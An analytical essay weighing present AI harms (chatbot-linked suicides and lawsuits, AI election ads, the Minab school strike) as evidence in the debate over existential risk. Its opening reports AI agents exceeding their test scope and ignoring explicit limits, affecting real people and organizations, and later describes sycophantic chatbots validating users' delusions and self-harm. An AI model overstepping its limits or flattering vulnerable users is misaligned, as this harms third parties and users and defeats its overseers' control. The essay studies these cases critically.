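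Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute and affected real people and organizations. A configuration error cannot explain this, because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access. But this was a hacking test with the usual safeguards off, and such tests may bring out behaviour that would not otherwise occur. The October cases make this less likely, because they include ordinary work such as scientific analysis and data collection.

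Unclear instructions may have caused some of the misbehaviour. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Anthropic thinks it might have prevented some of the failures by clearly stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits. The company also acknowledges that people give AI ambiguous tasks every day. Researchers could repeat the October tasks with explicit limits and count how often Claude still crosses them. If it almost never did, unclear instructions would explain most of the problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ignored explicit limits, so clearer wording may not be enough for every model.

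The choice of denominator can make the same company's models look very safe or very dangerous. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found only the four serious incidents, or one in every 120 million. The British test produced unsanctioned actions in 21% of its 43 runs. But most of Anthropic's records probably gave Claude no chance to reach an outside system, while the British runs were of a kind likely to elicit such actions. Neither figure measures how often a model doing normal work bypasses a restriction when it has a way to. Barnett and colleagues' view that developers steadily fix such problems implies that this rate will fall with each new model, including for restrictions that developers did not train it to respect. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory implies that it will fall mainly for the kinds of restriction that developers have already tested.

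## Harms to people that opposed camps cite as confirmation

The false tip about the Philadelphia murder did not harm the investigation, but other uses of AI may have contributed to deaths. Such harms directly support the ethics-focused view's claims about the present. If a chatbot encourages a teenager's thoughts of suicide, AI is doing serious damage now, and that conclusion requires no transfer assumption.

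Many people in the ethics-focused camp also think that present harms should come before possible future ones, which does not follow from the harms alone. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would prevent 1,000 deaths from existing AI products over ten years. The second would cut the risk that AI kills everyone in that time by a thousandth of its size, whatever its size is. With eight billion people alive, the second programme's value depends almost entirely on the risk:

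| Chance that AI kills everyone within ten years | Expected lives saved by the second programme |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800,000 |
| 1 in 8,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 5 million | 1.6 |

Suppose new evidence doubles the number of deaths the first programme would prevent. The two programmes would then be equally good if the risk were 1 in 4,000, rather than 1 in 8,000. Only people whose estimate of the risk lies between those figures would change their minds about which programme to fund. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at one in five million could both accept the evidence and keep their priorities.

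The comparison also assumes that probably saving a life is worth as much as a small chance of saving many, if the expected number of lives saved is the same. Many people reject that, and counting present victims cannot settle the question. It also cannot settle a disagreement about people who do not exist yet, which Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) discuss in *AI and the falling sky*. The philosopher Toby Ord counts millions of future generations, which makes preventing extinction look far more valuable. Jecker and colleagues answer that nobody is wronged by never existing, and they stress fairness to groups that are already disadvantaged. Their answer does not apply to the eight billion people alive today, who would be wronged if AI killed them.

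### Delusion and suicide linked to chatbots

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI over his suicide. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* describes their claim that ChatGPT had validated his thoughts of self-harm. Seven more lawsuits followed in California that November, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reported the plaintiffs' claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and delusion even when they had no earlier mental health problems.

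States then began to sue. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes Kentucky's January 2026 case against the chatbot company Character Technologies as the first of its kind by a state. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states did so on October 14. They allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

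The number of suicides among chatbot users is poor evidence that chatbots cause suicides. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 50,000 would take their own lives each year if it did not exist. Hundreds of suicides among its users would then be unsurprising even if the chatbot caused none of them, and people in distress may be especially likely to confide in a chatbot. The conversations are better evidence, because they show whether the chatbot urged someone to get help or agreed that life was meaningless. An appalling conversation can show that the product behaved dangerously, though it cannot prove that the person would otherwise have lived.

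Soares sees misalignment in these cases. *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots* (Milmo, 2025) reports his view that Adam Raine's death should serve as a warning about superintelligence, because ChatGPT had behaved in a way its makers did not want. Chatbot-induced delusion is also on the "alien drives" list. Soares and Yudkowsky have declined to argue that small harms are a sign of larger ones to come, so the warning must be that OpenAI could not make its product do what it intended, and that developers may fail in the same way with something more powerful.

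The lawsuits allege negligence and deception. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) blames OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" and asks the court to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. It also criticizes a memory feature, on by default, that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations and so simulate a personal bond. According to PPC Land, the complaint cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which helped bring the seven California suits, alleges that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o without proper testing.

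PPC Land calls this sycophancy "a designed feature", while Soares says that the makers did not want what happened. Both could be right, because a company can want an agreeable product without wanting it to agree with a suicidal teenager. The two readings differ on whether OpenAI could have made an agreeable product that did not do this if it had taken more care.

Narayanan and Kapoor count these cases among the social effects of technology that are hard to foresee. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that the harmful effects of sycophancy "have taken most observers by surprise." They add in a footnote that people, including themselves, had widely discussed chatbots' possible effects on mental health, mostly by analogy with social media. But they say it is much harder to predict which effects will appear and how to avoid them.

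This conflicts with the negligence reading, because a company is usually negligent only if it should have foreseen the danger. The date of each case therefore matters. In April 2025 OpenAI admitted that it had made ChatGPT's personality too sycophantic. In December, 42 attorneys general urged more than a dozen technology companies to add safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs. The earliest cases may have surprised the companies, but a similar death in 2026 would be hard to call a surprise.

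OpenAI's internal records, which courts can order it to hand over, could provide more evidence for one reading over the other. Records showing that managers released the product even though staff knew users were at risk would support the negligence reading, while records showing that staff worked hard to remove the behaviour and kept failing would support Soares's. If the teenagers' version of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 sharply reduces dangerous conversations, that would suggest that ordinary product safety measures can control the problem, at least in systems like today's.

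The lawsuits are some evidence of how society responds to AI. The states are using consumer protection law, as they did against social media companies. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect existing institutions to adapt this way. Ethics-focused critics can reply that the institutions acted only after people had died. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows that the states object to OpenAI's hacking agents as well as its chatbot, so officials can apparently act on two kinds of AI danger at once.

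### Manipulated elections

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. The next large test was the US midterm elections of November 2026.

By one count, political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in those elections (Nieman Lab, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, 2026, citing Poynter). About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which was therefore below about $62,000. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) describes uses ranging from replacing stock footage to fabricating a monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose it.

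Whether this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor depends on what "manipulate" means. Campaigns now use AI, and some use it to show voters things that never happened. Richards and colleagues had warned that image generators could do this, so their claim about the present has held up well. But the spending total is a poor measure of deception, because it includes ads that used AI only to save money on filming. None of these figures shows that AI changed how anyone voted or who won.

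Narayanan and Kapoor's remark was accurate about the evidence in September 2025, but the midterms weaken the conclusion readers might have drawn from it, that fears about AI in elections were simply mistaken. Those fears may have been early. The speed of the change counts against the view that adoption will be slow, but less than it seems to, because a bad advertisement does a campaign little harm and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where errors have serious consequences.

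The midterms are weaker evidence about catastrophe. In the 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, skeptics said they would become much more worried if an AI intentionally swung an election, but in the midterms, people decided what to say and used AI to say it. An experiment could at least measure what AI added. Researchers could randomly assign voters to see either a deceptive AI-made ad or a version with the same message made by actors, then compare how far each group's opinions moved. If the two ads worked equally well, AI's main effect would be to make deception cheaper. This could still do great damage, but it would not suggest that AI has superhuman powers of persuasion.

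### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

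Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

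Someone with an ethics-focused view can cite the undisputed facts that children died in a campaign that relied on AI and that the public still had no official explanation nine months later. Outsiders have little chance of holding anyone responsible if even the company that makes a model cannot tell whether the military used it in a particular strike, and this criticism applies even if Maven worked perfectly.

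The case could support or weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organizations will keep consequential decisions away from unproven systems. If officers checked each target properly and old intelligence misled them, the strike was the kind of human failure that armies made long before they had AI. If officers approved whatever the system proposed, the organization in effect let it make a life-and-death decision, despite their formal approval. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which leaves little time for careful checks unless many teams work in parallel.

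The Minab case offers less support to people who fear catastrophe, because nobody has reported that an AI pursued an aim of its own there. It could support the narrower claim that competition and war push people to trust AI before it deserves trust, which would also matter if the AI were much more capable.

Uncertainty about what caused the Minab disaster weakens it as evidence. Suppose one view holds that armies will rely on AI too early, and another holds that they will not. The first gives a 4% chance to a disaster like this in which AI was decisive, and the second gives it 1%. Both give a 4% chance to a similar disaster caused by bad intelligence alone. If nobody knows which kind of disaster happened, it favours the first view by 8 to 5, or 1.6 to 1. Finding that AI was decisive would raise this ratio to 4 to 1, while finding that bad intelligence alone was the cause would lower it to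 1 to 1. The Pentagon has not yet released the evidence needed to establish whether Minab was a case of AI failure.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Jecker and colleagues argue that existential risk diverts attention from immediate threats because it grabs headlines. In 2023 the editors of Nature went further and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The 2024 paper *Big bang, low bar* responds to their editorial. The claim about distraction, unlike the question of what deserves priority, is about cause and effect, so researchers can test it.

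*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. All groups then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

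The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
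| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If the headlines distracted people, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only one did, by 0.42 points in the second experiment, and that fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 in that experiment implies that the true effect was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 would be surprising. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

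The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines does not make people dismiss present harms. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and the participants came from a paid survey website. Participants could also rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them, so legislators might neglect present harms even if every voter stayed worried about them. Hoes's statement to the University of Zurich was more cautious than the paper's title. She said that the discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the study does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

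Some evidence about those institutions comes from 2023, when extinction first became a prominent topic. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants that year to groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms, but did not say over how many years. Google searches for well-known critics of present-day AI stayed level or rose. However, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November were on subjects related to extinction, and only one was on democracy, rights and fairness.

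These figures are evidence against a large and immediate diversion of effort. They cannot rule out a smaller one, because ChatGPT had made every AI topic more popular. If funding for work on present harms rose by half but would have doubled without talk of extinction, that talk would have diverted money even though the total grew. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so grants made in 2023 may reflect earlier worries.

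In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find a similar gap in critics' argument that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Even if the talk did attract money, some of that money could pay for work on current problems.

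Attention may also be moving in the opposite direction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They say that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public action. This gives people who fear extinction a reason to talk about chatbots and suicide, whether or not the deaths are good evidence for their view.

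Establishing whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms would not show which danger is greater. If such talk did take money from work on present harms, that would count against it, but it might still be justified if the risk of extinction were high.

### Present harms as steps towards catastrophe

Some researchers reject the choice between the two dangers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that today's AI can make an existential catastrophe more likely even without superintelligence. They use Ord's term "risk factor" for something that may not destroy humanity's future by itself but raises the chance that something else will, or weakens our ability to respond. A common example is a war between great powers, which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

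Recommendation algorithms may polarize voters, which could make politicians less willing to compromise and prevent them from dealing with a pandemic or climate change. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power permanently. An arms race could increase the risk of nuclear war and tempt developers to neglect safety when they build general AI.

Of the three cases, deceptive election ads fit these paths well, because they could damage voters' trust and a government's ability to act. Minab is relevant if it shows that military competition leads people to rely on AI too soon. Chatbot-induced delusion is terrible for its victims but doesn't obviously fit any of the paths.

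Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes the stronger claim that many smaller disruptions from AI could gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh calls this an "accumulative" catastrophe, as opposed to a "decisive" one, in which a superintelligence causes sudden ruin. The paper's example is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

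Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic can also support the objection, since the interconnected world took a severe shock and did not collapse.

If either account is right, present harms can be evidence about catastrophe, but a plausible path from a harm to disaster is not enough to make it evidence. Almost everyone expects AI to cause some harm every year, so another year of harm does little to separate the accumulative view from the rival view that society absorbs such harms. A view that treats every lawsuit, deepfake and mistaken air strike as a step towards collapse, without specifying how many steps there are, is also too vague to gain much support from any of them.

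The two views differ more clearly about recovery. Suppose there is a 60% chance that public trust will take longer to recover after each successive AI scandal if the accumulative view is right, and a 20% chance if its rival is right. Slower recovery would then favour the accumulative view by 3 to 1, and if recovery did not slow, that would favour the rival by 2 to 1. The chatbot cases offer some evidence for both views, because the deaths are damage but the lawsuits and the safeguards for teenagers are attempts at repair. Anyone who counts only the damage will conclude that harm is accumulating, whether or not it is.

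Kasirzadeh recognizes that such measurements are missing, and recommends computer simulations and better monitoring. Where the critical thresholds lie, and which early warnings would show that society was close to one, are left as open questions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no probabilities either, and call comparisons of size drawn from their diagram "speculative at best." They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, such as help in responding to pandemics, so the paths they describe could all be real even if AI reduced existential risk on balance.

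Evidence for accumulative risk is not necessarily evidence for the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Forged media and failing institutions could lead to collapse without any AI having goals of its own, and a superintelligence could defeat a healthy society. The two risks overlap where weak institutions or an arms race would make people worse at controlling a powerful AI. Where they don't overlap, they call for different remedies. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies to monitor particular sectors for accumulative risk, and central controls on advanced AI, like those on nuclear weapons, for decisive risk. Damage to elections could be a good argument for the monitoring, but someone who wants to halt the development of superintelligence would still have to show that people could not control it.
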